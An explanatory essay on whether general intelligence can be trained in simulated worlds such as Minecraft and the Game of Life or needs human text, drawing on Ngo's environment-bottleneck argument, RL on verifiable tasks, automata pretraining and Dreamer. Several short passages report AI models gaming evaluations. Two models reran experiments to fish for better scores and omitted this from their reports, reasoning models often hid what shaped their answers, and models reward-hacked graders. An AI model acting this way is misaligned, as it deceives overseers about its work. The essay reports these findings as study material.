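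Agents succeed more often at shorter and better-defined research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

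None of this shows that text alone is enough, because developers also trained these systems with a great deal of reinforcement learning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two forms of it among the important recent changes, one that rewards answers people prefer and one that rewards answers a program can verify. It also mentions private data from human experts. Ngo's doubt about models trained only on language is therefore still unresolved, even though language models can now reason well enough to prove famous conjectures.

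The record is also an imperfect comparison between the two routes. AI companies have spent far more on systems that start with text than on agents that start from scratch, and some of the difference in results must come from that. The record supports janus's view that human data offered the easier route, but it doesn't show how much harder the other route would be.

### Whether people can understand the result

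janus also thought that training on human data would make an AI more comprehensible to people, since it would use something recognisable as language. This is probably true in comparison with an agent that had never met human language, but it has limits. In the experiment that Owen and Bye describe, reviewers could read the models' reasoning and see that both had rerun almost identical experiments so that luck would raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, however, and Sol's left them out. Even the reasoning can omit what produced an answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Mathematicians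 have a different problem, which is that many AI-written papers are "almost impenetrable to human minds", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a version that a computer could check. Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge found that this version did not correspond to the written paper, and OpenAI said that its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

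## The case that most environments do not reward general intelligence

Ngo's doubt about language models came from a broader argument in his 2020 post *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. People who predict when AGI will arrive usually look at computing power and algorithms, and Ngo thought they underrated the environment. A network large enough for general intelligence may never develop it if nothing in its training pushes it that way. This is a problem for Cannell's simulated worlds and could be one for janus's human text too.

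### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo wants to know two things about an environment: how much better general agents do in it than narrow ones, and how directly training leads to a general agent. He explains both with a loss landscape. The loss is a number that measures how badly a network performs. Suppose that every possible setting of the network's weights is a place on a map, and that the height of the ground there is the loss. Training starts at a random place and keeps taking small steps downhill. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step, then

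$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\nabla L$ points in the steepest uphill direction.

If narrow agents perform just as well as general ones, training will most likely produce a narrow agent, because general agents are only one of many equally good solutions. Even if general agents perform much better, training can get stuck on a narrow agent when every small change makes performance worse. Suppose a Minecraft agent has learned to collect wood by attacking whatever is in front of it. It could collect far more by making tools and planning its trips, but a half-learned plan wastes time and brings in less wood than the simple habit, so training would tend to preserve the habit.

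The easy-paths hypothesis, as Ngo calls it, is that general agents do far better in many environments and training can reach them there by a favourable route. The hard-paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complex ones made up of many separate tasks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that hard paths could be the norm even if the best possible agent in most environments would be a general one.

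Ngo assumed that training would work roughly as it does now and that researchers would build little knowledge into the network. A perfect optimiser would find the solution with the lowest loss, however uneven the loss landscape was.

### Ngo's reasons for expecting hard paths

Researchers have repeatedly picked tasks because they seemed to need general intelligence, then solved them with systems that lacked it. The systems that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft, for example, were useful only in those games. Ngo argues that this happens because neural networks are very good at doing exactly what they get feedback for. A large network can even memorise random answers if its trainers reward them.

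Trainers can only score a network on particular tasks, and they have no principled way to reward it for being good at tasks it has never seen. They can train it on many different tasks, but never on anything like the full range they would want an AGI to handle. People somehow manage this kind of generalisation, since they can do mathematics although evolution never selected them for it. Regularisation techniques discourage a network from memorising its training data. Ngo expected these to help, but he thought nobody knew whether they would produce generalisation this broad.

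He also proposed a thought experiment in which an animal species gets as many neurons as people have, without its brain becoming heavier or using more energy. Its body stays the same, and its brain evolves for about a hundred million years with no human contact. Ngo expected nearly every species to gain some new skills useful in its surroundings, but he thought most would never do advanced mathematics or work out scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary to gain much from communicating. Others cannot handle complex tools, or would soon get so good at exploiting their prey that more intelligence would bring little benefit.

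The thought experiment depends on Ngo's guess about how it would turn out, but it separates the size of a brain from the pressures on it. Ngo listed many features of human life that may have supplied the right pressures, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers. If several of them were needed together, designers of simulated worlds have a lot to get right. He thought flexible handling of objects would be especially hard to simulate, and that even the best video games were far from supporting it. Minecraft seems a fair example, since its agents change the world mostly by removing and placing whole blocks.

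### What human evolution can tell us

Humans became generally intelligent in an environment that nobody designed for that purpose. Ngo argued that this is much weaker evidence against his view than it looks, because even if only one planet in a trillion produced general intelligence, whoever asked how it arose would live on that planet. One commenter summarized his argument as saying that elephants did not evolve human-level intelligence, despite their large brains and social lives. Ngo replied that his claim was that they *would* not. The fact that they have not done so yet is little evidence for this, because if elephants had got there first, they would now be asking why primates had not.

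*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this selection effect by comparing a universe in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one in which it evolves on only 1 in $10^{1000}$. In both, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. The right conclusion depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is still disputed. The paper illustrates the dispute with a coin toss. God creates 10 people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first 10 rooms.

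Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people would be after tails, so finding yourself there makes the probability of heads 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption also treats your existence as evidence that there are more people. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you check your room number, and the two effects cancel, leaving even odds.

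Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption favours the universe with easy intelligence by a factor of about $10^{1000}$, because that universe contains so many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that we evolved does not favour either universe, so we have to look for facts that the selection effect does not guarantee.

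Fairly clever animals evolved several times. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses now use tools and have good memories. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on branches separate from ours. We were bound to find that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but this selection effect doesn't extend to other branches, so these cases suggest that getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow's brain is not extraordinarily hard. Shulman notes in a set of slides that the difficulty could lie elsewhere. The step from a crow's or chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's could be very hard, or the wormlike ancestor could have had an unusually good brain design that all these animals inherited.

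The other evidence is the timing of evolution on Earth. Suppose intelligence required several steps that would each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where they all happened in time, the steps would be spread fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last one and the end of the habitable period. Earth is more than four billion years old and probably has about a billion habitable years left. In the models Shulman and Bostrom discuss, this makes more than about seven such steps unlikely and allows at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

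They conclude that these facts partly answer the selection objection. The facts do not rule out hard paths, however, because Ngo's argument requires only one very hard step between chimpanzees and people.

The record doesn't rule that out. The absence of other species with human-level intelligence doesn't settle the question either, since humans may have occupied that niche and driven their closest rivals extinct.

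Shulman and Bostrom also argue that an artificial world quite unlike nature might be a better place to evolve intelligence than a faithful copy of nature. Natural selection often works against intelligence, because a cleverer brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal likely to die young gains too little from it to make up for these disadvantages. Engineers can remove the disadvantages and set a series of tests that gradually get harder.

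### The objections to Ngo's post

One commenter replied that environments were not holding AI research back. Nobody had failed to master Go because they lacked a good Go simulator, and agents still struggled with some of the Atari games they already had. GPT-3 had not gone through all its training text once. Ngo conceded that the claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the decades ahead. He asked what researchers would do if they had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If they would not know what to train on, environments would eventually become the bottleneck. He also suggested that it might help to mark which passages in GPT-3's training text contained good reasoning.

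Byrnes, who had raised the chicken-and-egg problem about language, put more weight on architecture. He thought that transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, could not reason however large they were, and that a better design might become an AGI by learning from the same text. Ngo replied that a network's architecture determines how powerfully it can learn, but most of what it learns comes from its environment. He relied on Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods with human knowledge built in. He argued that if GPT-3 predicted text well without reasoning, that was some evidence that the task did not require reasoning, much as Deep Blue had shown that chess did not. Shah broadly agreed, but added that nobody yet knew whether larger transformers would reason.

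Hard paths had been a central reason why Shah expected AGI later than many of his colleagues did. He came to doubt them because GPT-3 could do a wide variety of tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, which led him to think that designing the environment might not be so difficult. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. By the time of Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo considered reasoning necessary for AGI but doubted that it would need a new architecture.

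### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Developers later did something similar to Ngo's idea of marking good reasoning, but they mostly had a program mark the answers. In the basic method, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Mathematics and programming suit this method because their answers are easy to check. OpenAI's o1 started the trend in 2024, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 learned to stop and reconsider its own work, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

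The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model try each question many times and compares the attempts with one another. In its simplest form, an attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. If a quarter of the attempts are right, each right one scores 0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25, and training makes the right ones more likely. If every attempt fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing.

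This is a concrete form of Ngo's question about paths. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If its success rate is one in a million, the chance is about 1 in 16,000. Learning to predict text gives a model a starting point from which further training can improve it on many problems. An agent with random weights usually gets no signal to improve from, like the Minecraft agent that would almost never hit a tree 60 times in a row.

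Researchers disagree about how far this training takes a model beyond what it learned from text. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which training made models better at solving problems on the first try, but often no better, and sometimes worse, when they were allowed many tries. For example, a model that solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time will very probably solve both if given 256 tries at each. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, the model will do much better on first tries but will never solve the second problem, however many tries it gets.

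Other findings suggest that much of the ability was already there. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models already backtrack and check their work before this training, and that the training mainly teaches them when to do so. It also cites a finding that, in one family of models, starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the improvement.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, with evidence that models can combine simple skills into chains of reasoning that were absent before. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. Practice on easier problems could make the model more reliable at each step even when the long problem gives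 no reward, and for most purposes a rise from one in a million to 12% is a new ability.

The evidence about backtracking suggests that predicting text taught models more reasoning than Ngo expected, though no one has cleanly tested his doubt about text alone. Later results are clearer evidence against Byrnes's view that transformers could not reason. In November 2026, as thezvi recounts in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Advanced mathematics was among the achievements Ngo thought most of his large-brained animals would never reach.

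Consistent with Ngo's remark about feedback, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding a model for correct answers did not ensure that its written reasoning affected the answer, or that another model could work out the answer from that reasoning. To test the reasoning's effect, the researchers cut it short and measured how much the answer changed.

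### Building environments for agents

By 2026, language model developers faced Ngo's bottleneck. Barber and Denain interviewed or consulted 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for an Epoch AI newsletter, and described creating good tasks as a key bottleneck. In this industry, an environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website, with tasks and an automatic grader. Typical tasks cost \$200 to \$2,000 each, and an elaborate copy of a program such as Slack could cost about \$300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over \$1 billion on environments in a year.

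The interviewees wanted tasks with what one called a "smooth gradient" of difficulty. Many wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first, and might drop a task once it succeeded about 70% of the time. Their main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the solution in a later version of the code. A grader can therefore make cheating easier to learn than the intended skill.

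Some training environments now simulate whole companies. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces* describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer simulated by the company Turing, with financial records, performance reviews, emails and office gossip. These worlds are full of pre-built abstractions, and an agent that started from scratch could not read its instructions. If these worlds succeed as training environments, that would tell us little about whether such an agent could learn from Minecraft's blocks.

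It is also unclear how general the resulting skills are. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that training often improves a model in only one domain, such as making slides, so developers buy many environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that skills from mathematics tasks carry over less well than others. However, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* notes that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken without being explicitly trained to. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, a February 2026 paper, training in one simulated company raised a model's success rate on new tasks from 25% to 37%. Those tasks came from the same company, so they were a fairly mild test of generality.

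In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six leading models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Developers might close this gap by building environments for the same kinds of work, but that would not show whether the models could learn a new job without an environment made for it.

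## What can be learned from a world with simple rules

Cannell and janus agreed that Minecraft is complex enough in principle for AGI, and janus said the same of the Game of Life. Since the Game of Life is so much simpler, it is a good place to see how much that agreement proves. The mathematician John Conway devised it in 1970. Someone chooses which cells of an endless square grid are live and which are dead, then applies two rules to every cell at once, over and over:

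- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

Five live cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A larger pattern called a gun sends out gliders at regular intervals. People can build logic circuits from these parts by letting a glider stand for 1 and a missing glider for 0. Two gliders that collide in the right way destroy each other. If a gun's steady stream crosses a stream of data, the gun's gliders get through only where the data has gaps, so the crossing works as a NOT gate, turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Other collisions provide the remaining logic gates and a way to store bits.

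LifeWiki's *Universal computer* lists several complete machines built in the Game of Life, from Paul Rendell's Turing machine of 2000 to a 32-bit computer that a forum member posted in December 2024. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* explains that a grid with suitable rules can emulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and can therefore compute anything computable if Turing's thesis is right. So if a human-level mind is a kind of computation, some arrangement of live and dead cells would carry it out.

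Minecraft players build computers from redstone, a material that carries signals like a wire. A redstone torch goes out when the block it is attached to receives a signal. If two wires lead to that block, the torch stays lit only when both are off, and engineers can build any digital circuit from this one gate. According to GamesRadar+'s *Minecraft community stunned as mythical player vanishes for 3 years*, a player called sammyuri, who had already built a version of Minecraft inside Minecraft, released a video of a redstone language model on 28 September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Famed gamer creates working 5 million parameter ChatGPT AI model in Minecraft* reports that the model, CraftGPT, has 5,087,280 parameters and takes up about 438 million blocks. It has a vocabulary of 1,920 tokens and takes hours to reply, according to PC Gamer's *The gamers have done it again*. Sammyuri warned that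 its replies are often off topic or garbage.

Sammyuri trained CraftGPT outside Minecraft, in Python, on a collection of simple English conversations. The redstone circuits in the game only run the trained model.

### Why expressiveness is not enough

Even if a mind could be built from the parts of a world, a learner placed in that world would not necessarily become a mind. Similarly, a stack of blank paper has room for many mathematical proofs, but a child left alone with it would not learn much mathematics.

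Suppose a network learns by predicting the next step of the Game of Life. A cell and its eight neighbours can be in only $2^9 = 512$ combinations of states, and the two rules determine the cell's next state in each. Once the network has learned the rules, its predictions are perfect, so there are no errors left for training to correct. This is true even if the grid contains a working computer, because the network can predict every cell of the computer without recognising that it is one.

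A learner that acts would have a different problem, because the Game of Life has no goals or rewards. Another approach would be to fill a huge grid at random and wait for intelligent patterns to evolve. But if a machine needed every cell in a 100-by-100 square to be right, a random square would match it with a probability of about 1 in $10^{3010}$, and the computers people have built in the Game of Life are much larger. Evolution might produce intelligent patterns through simpler ones that copy themselves, but nobody knows how large a grid or how much time it would need. janus also said it was unclear how to use the Game of Life to train an AGI.

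### What Minecraft can teach

An agent can learn much more in Minecraft than in the Game of Life. It can learn to find its way around, remember where it left things, prepare for the night and avoid lava. But the physics is coarse. Most blocks stay where a player puts them, so cutting through the bottom of a tree leaves the top hanging in the air. An agent has little chance to learn about balance, friction or leverage, or how to tie a knot.

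The game's simplicity can also leave an agent unprepared for a messier world. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a planning system for underwater vehicles that engineers developed in simulation. In the simulator, the system's perceptions changed only when something had really changed. At sea the sensor readings were noisy, and the system could get stuck making new plans until engineers simplified its input. Minecraft's blocks are similarly tidy, since every block of plain stone looks and behaves the same.

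Minecraft's tools are a bigger limitation. Someone in a real forest can sharpen a stone and tie it to a stick, and a slightly sharper stone will cut slightly better. Ngo thought training needs this kind of path, where small improvements are rewarded. Minecraft instead has a fixed list of recipes. An almost correct arrangement of planks and sticks usually makes nothing, and no amount of experimenting will produce a tool the designers left out.

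Players can still invent things by arranging blocks, as CraftGPT shows. They build traps, automatic farms and machines. But the game seldom requires much ingenuity. A player with a shelter, a bed and a small wheat field can survive indefinitely without designing a circuit.

A player alone in the game also has nobody to talk to. Animals and monsters follow fixed routines, and villagers trade from set lists and cannot be persuaded of anything, so an agent gains nothing from explaining an idea or working out what someone else believes. A shared server can add other players, but how much an agent learns from them depends on who they are.

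Minecraft also contains human concepts beyond those in its icons and recipe book. The recipe for a pickaxe arranges the materials in roughly the shape of one, which helps only a player who has seen a pickaxe. The order of the tools, from wood to stone to iron, loosely follows human history. The designers decided that rock comes in a few distinct kinds and gave each item an English name.

These concepts make experimental results harder to interpret. If an agent succeeds from scratch, that is partly because people divided the world into convenient kinds and made useful tools available. If it fails, the cause may be a recipe that makes sense only to someone who already knows the tool. In either case, we couldn't tell exactly what an agent could learn from physics and objects alone.

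### Worlds that are too big for the learner

Yudkowsky's definition of a rich domain depends on what people can search and rule out. AI researchers have also tried to define richness relative to the learning system. Doctor and colleagues distinguish the complexity a domain has by itself from the complexity that depends on the agent and its skills.

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis is that in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. When Javed presented the idea in 2023, Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) explained that such an agent cannot represent the best policy or the value of every situation, so it has to keep adjusting an approximation.

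Tic-tac-toe is a small world in this sense. Minecraft has far more possible states than any network could store, but this alone does not make it a big world, because an agent that can mine safely in one cave can do much the same in millions of others. Even with the same blocks, building a city would be a bigger problem if the agent had rivals who kept learning.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that different AI models are converging on a shared way of representing reality. If Huh and colleagues are right, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulator might be able to act in the real world without further training. If Javed and Sutton are right, no simulator will capture everything, and the agent will have to choose what to remember and what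 to forget. The disagreement matters less for Minecraft, since nobody built it to model the real world accurately.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) develop the idea by treating the agent as part of its environment, like a computer built in the Game of Life. Such an agent stays smaller than its world however much it grows. They use the Game of Life only to prove that such environments exist, and do not suggest programming an agent in it.

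They also propose a goal called interactivity, which requires an agent to make its behaviour increasingly complex while keeping it predictable from its own experience. They measure it by how much lower the agent's prediction errors are than those of a copy that has stopped learning. In their tests, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps most networks use, did better as they grew.

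This suggests that a world with simple rules need not run out of things to learn, because the agent's own behaviour can keep creating new ones. But what the agent learns, such as how to predict its own increasingly elaborate behaviour, could be useless anywhere else.

### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in data. Suppose you want to send someone a dataset $X$ in as few bits as possible. You first send a program $P$ that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then use those probabilities to encode the actual one. If the program must run within a time limit $T$, the best choice is

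$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that are fast enough. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity. The other term, evaluated for that program, is its time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

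A million coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program for predicting them only has to give heads and tails equal probability. A million alternating 0s and 1s have very little of either.

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. The area is small if the network learns everything immediately or never improves, and large if it keeps improving for a long time. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another, usually ranks datasets similarly but takes 2 to 10 times as long.

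Finzi and colleagues' clearest example uses a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have 8 combinations of values, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. They took random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained networks to predict the final row from the first.

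| Rule | A cell's next value | What happened in training | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | The network soon predicted nearly perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The same as its left neighbour if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0; otherwise the opposite of its left neighbour | The network made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The opposite of its current value if either neighbour is 1; otherwise unchanged | The network improved slowly as it used more computing power | Medium | High |

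Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out, and the answer is the original row moved 48 places to the right. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the network finds no usable pattern. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel and collide, so a network that cannot work through all 48 steps can still improve by learning how the shapes behave. All three rules are very short, so knowing that a world's rules are simple is little help in judging how much can be learned from it.

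The same reasoning complicates the earlier point about the Game of Life. A network needs only the rules to predict one step ahead, but if it has to predict a thousand steps ahead without enough compute to work through each one, it would benefit from concepts such as "glider" and "gun". Nobody has to build these concepts into the world beforehand. Finzi and colleagues think the Game of Life probably produces this effect, though they have not proved it.

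A learner with more computing power may find less to learn. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict the final row directly and others to work through the rows in between. The step-by-step networks did worse with little computing power. Above a certain amount, they suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues consider this unusual and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data. It is still a problem for anyone hoping to get a very capable mind from a very simple world, because a powerful enough predictor could skip the interesting concepts.

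Finzi and colleagues compared several kinds of natural data and found that text had the highest epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. The ranking gives some support to janus's preference for human text, but epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, which may be irrelevant to a given task. When Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final position placed before the moves, epiplexity was higher than with the moves first. These networks were better at judging who was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

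The definition also treats the dataset as given, but an agent's experience depends on what it does. If an agent stands in a Minecraft field all day, its experience will have much lower epiplexity than that of an agent that explores caves and builds machines.

### Training on automata

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, tested whether this kind of structure is useful for other tasks. They trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model design, from scratch, each on data from a single one-dimensional rule. They then froze each network's internal layers and trained only new input and output layers on three tasks. Two were to continue a sequence of shapes that changed colour, position or orientation, and the third was to predict moves in games between strong chess players. Because the internal layers were frozen, any difference between the networks had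 to come mostly from the automata they had been trained on.

Networks trained on more complex rules generally learned the shape tasks in fewer rounds of training. On chess, the best results came from rules that mix order and disorder. Some chaotic rules did worse, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" where data is hard to predict but still has patterns. Networks trained on complex rules also attended more to earlier rows, although they needed only the current one. Predicting five steps ahead did not work better than predicting one.

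"Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos" conjectures that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". That goes far beyond its results. The shape tasks were small grid puzzles, fairly close to the training data, and the networks needed records of human games before they could predict chess moves. The findings about chaotic rules also suggest that the type of complexity matters.

Later work tested whether such training helps with language. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, describe several precursors from 2025. As training data, Bloem used the output of networks with random weights, and Hu and colleagues used formal languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. Lee and colleagues wanted more varied data whose complexity they could control.

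The researchers used 12-by-12 grids whose cells could be in any of 10 states. A tiny neural network with random weights determined how each cell changed based on its neighbours, and every training sequence had a new network and therefore a new rule. They divided each grid into two-by-two patches, treated each patch as a token, and trained a language model to predict the next one. To do this well, the model had to work out an unfamiliar rule from the earlier part of the sequence. They discarded the most repetitive sequences, which were those that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less.

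Lee and colleagues trained models with between 400 million and 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this data, then gave them ordinary training on web text, mathematics or computer code. For comparison, they trained other models that skipped the first stage or spent it on nested brackets or ordinary text. All models that went through a given stage were trained on the same number of tokens in that stage.

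The automata worked best, typically reducing the final perplexity by 4% to 6% compared with skipping the first stage. Models also reached a given level of performance 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing between 20 equally likely options, and a 6% reduction would bring it to 18.8. The automata also did 5% better than a first stage with nearly ten times as much ordinary text.

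Gains on reasoning tests were mixed. With 32 tries per question, the share of school mathematics problems a model solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a varied set of reasoning tasks with four tries each, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. There was no statistically significant improvement on one programming test.

The models seem to have carried over a general way of using context. Lee and colleagues discarded the layers that translate tokens into and out of the network's internal code, so nothing tied to particular tokens could survive in those layers. They then reset other parts of the network one at a time. Resetting the attention layers, which determine which earlier tokens the network uses, did the most damage. After training on the automata, the models had 22 times as many attention components that match the current pattern to an earlier one as models with random weights. These components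 help a network detect that a sequence is repeating and copy what came next, which is useful in automata, English and code.

More complex worlds were not always better. The least compressible automata helped most with web text, but those of intermediate compressibility helped most with code. Automata with 10 or 15 cell states helped less as the amount of data grew, while those with two states kept improving the models. Lee and colleagues suspect that the larger set of rules contains richer worlds, but that random sampling is a poor way to find useful ones. This fits Ngo's view that complexity alone does not make an environment good for training.

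These experiments show that a model can learn something useful for language from data with no human content, but not that it can do without human text. The 3-billion-parameter models then trained on up to 98 billion tokens of text, so automata supplied only about one token in 600. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do most training on artificial data and add a limited amount of text for meaning. They have not tried this, and the largest language models train on trillions of tokens. People also chose the automata's complexity partly by checking what helped with human text.

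The experiments provide even less evidence about agents. The models did not act, explore or pursue a goal, and researchers supplied every sequence the models saw. Lee and colleagues also gave their models a new rule in every sequence, so memorising one rule would not have helped. Minecraft's landscapes change from game to game, but its recipes and physics stay the same, so an agent can do well by learning them once. Designers could change the recipes in every game to encourage agents to experiment, but the agents would still have to find the new recipes through their own actions.

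## What agents trained from scratch in simulated worlds have learned

Dreamer is the best-known agent to learn Minecraft by acting in it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) that, to their knowledge, it was the first to collect diamonds without human recordings or a planned curriculum. How much this result shows about Minecraft as a training world depends on what people supplied, what the agent learned, and whether it could use what it learned elsewhere.

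### How Dreamer learns

Dreamer consists of three neural networks that train together while the agent plays. The world model predicts what will happen next, the critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor chooses actions.

The world model does most of its work on a compressed version of the game. An encoder turns each observation into a short code. Another part of the network keeps a memory of earlier codes and actions, and uses it to guess the next code before the agent sees the next picture. Training lowers the sum

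$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is large if the model cannot rebuild the picture from the code or predict the reward, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ is large if it predicts the next code badly. The small term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ pushes the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict.

The actor trains on these predictions. Starting from a moment in the agent's past play, it picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the actor picks again, for about 16 steps. That is 0.8 seconds of Minecraft, and the next reward is usually much further off, so the critic estimates the reward that will come after the 16 steps. Actions that lead to more reward than the critic estimated become more likely. Dreamer trains on each step of real play about 32 times on average, which helps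 it learn from less play.

Dreamer learns mostly by predicting its observations. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 varied tasks by blocking different signals from shaping the world model. Performance depended mainly on the signal from reconstructing observations, and much less on the signals from predicting reward. So even an agent that people would call a reinforcement learner gets much of its knowledge through self-supervised learning, and a world made only of blocks can provide plenty of observations for this.

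### How much play, and how many diamonds

Hafner and colleagues trained ten Dreamer agents for 100 million steps each, and all ten found at least one diamond. At 20 steps a second, each agent played for about 58 days of game time, although the paper gives about 100 days. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* reports "nine days of continuous play", but nine days is the training time on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once.

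Finding one diamond in 58 days is much easier than finding diamonds reliably. In the preprint, Hafner and colleagues reported that by the end of training Dreamer got a diamond in 0.4% of its games. Each game lasted up to 30 minutes, which is long enough for an experienced human player to find one. Dreamer reached an average of 9.1 out of 12 milestones, roughly the point at which a player has iron ore and a furnace. Three other algorithms averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1, and none ever found a diamond.

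People made the task easier by giving the agent the ready-made crafting actions, the faster block breaking, only 25 actions to choose from, and a running record of the most it had held of each item, so it could tell which milestones it had already reached. The faster block breaking was essential because an agent acting at random would otherwise almost never get its first log. Hafner and colleagues argue that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft interesting, which seems fair.

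### What the milestones were worth

The milestone rewards are a bigger qualification, because they make the task much easier to learn. Suppose getting a diamond takes twelve steps, and an untrained agent completes each one by chance once in 100 tries. If only the diamond earns a reward, the agent has to get all twelve steps right in a row by chance, which takes about $100^{12} = 10^{24}$ tries. If every step earns a reward and the agent keeps what it has learned, it needs about 100 tries per step, or about 1,200 in all.

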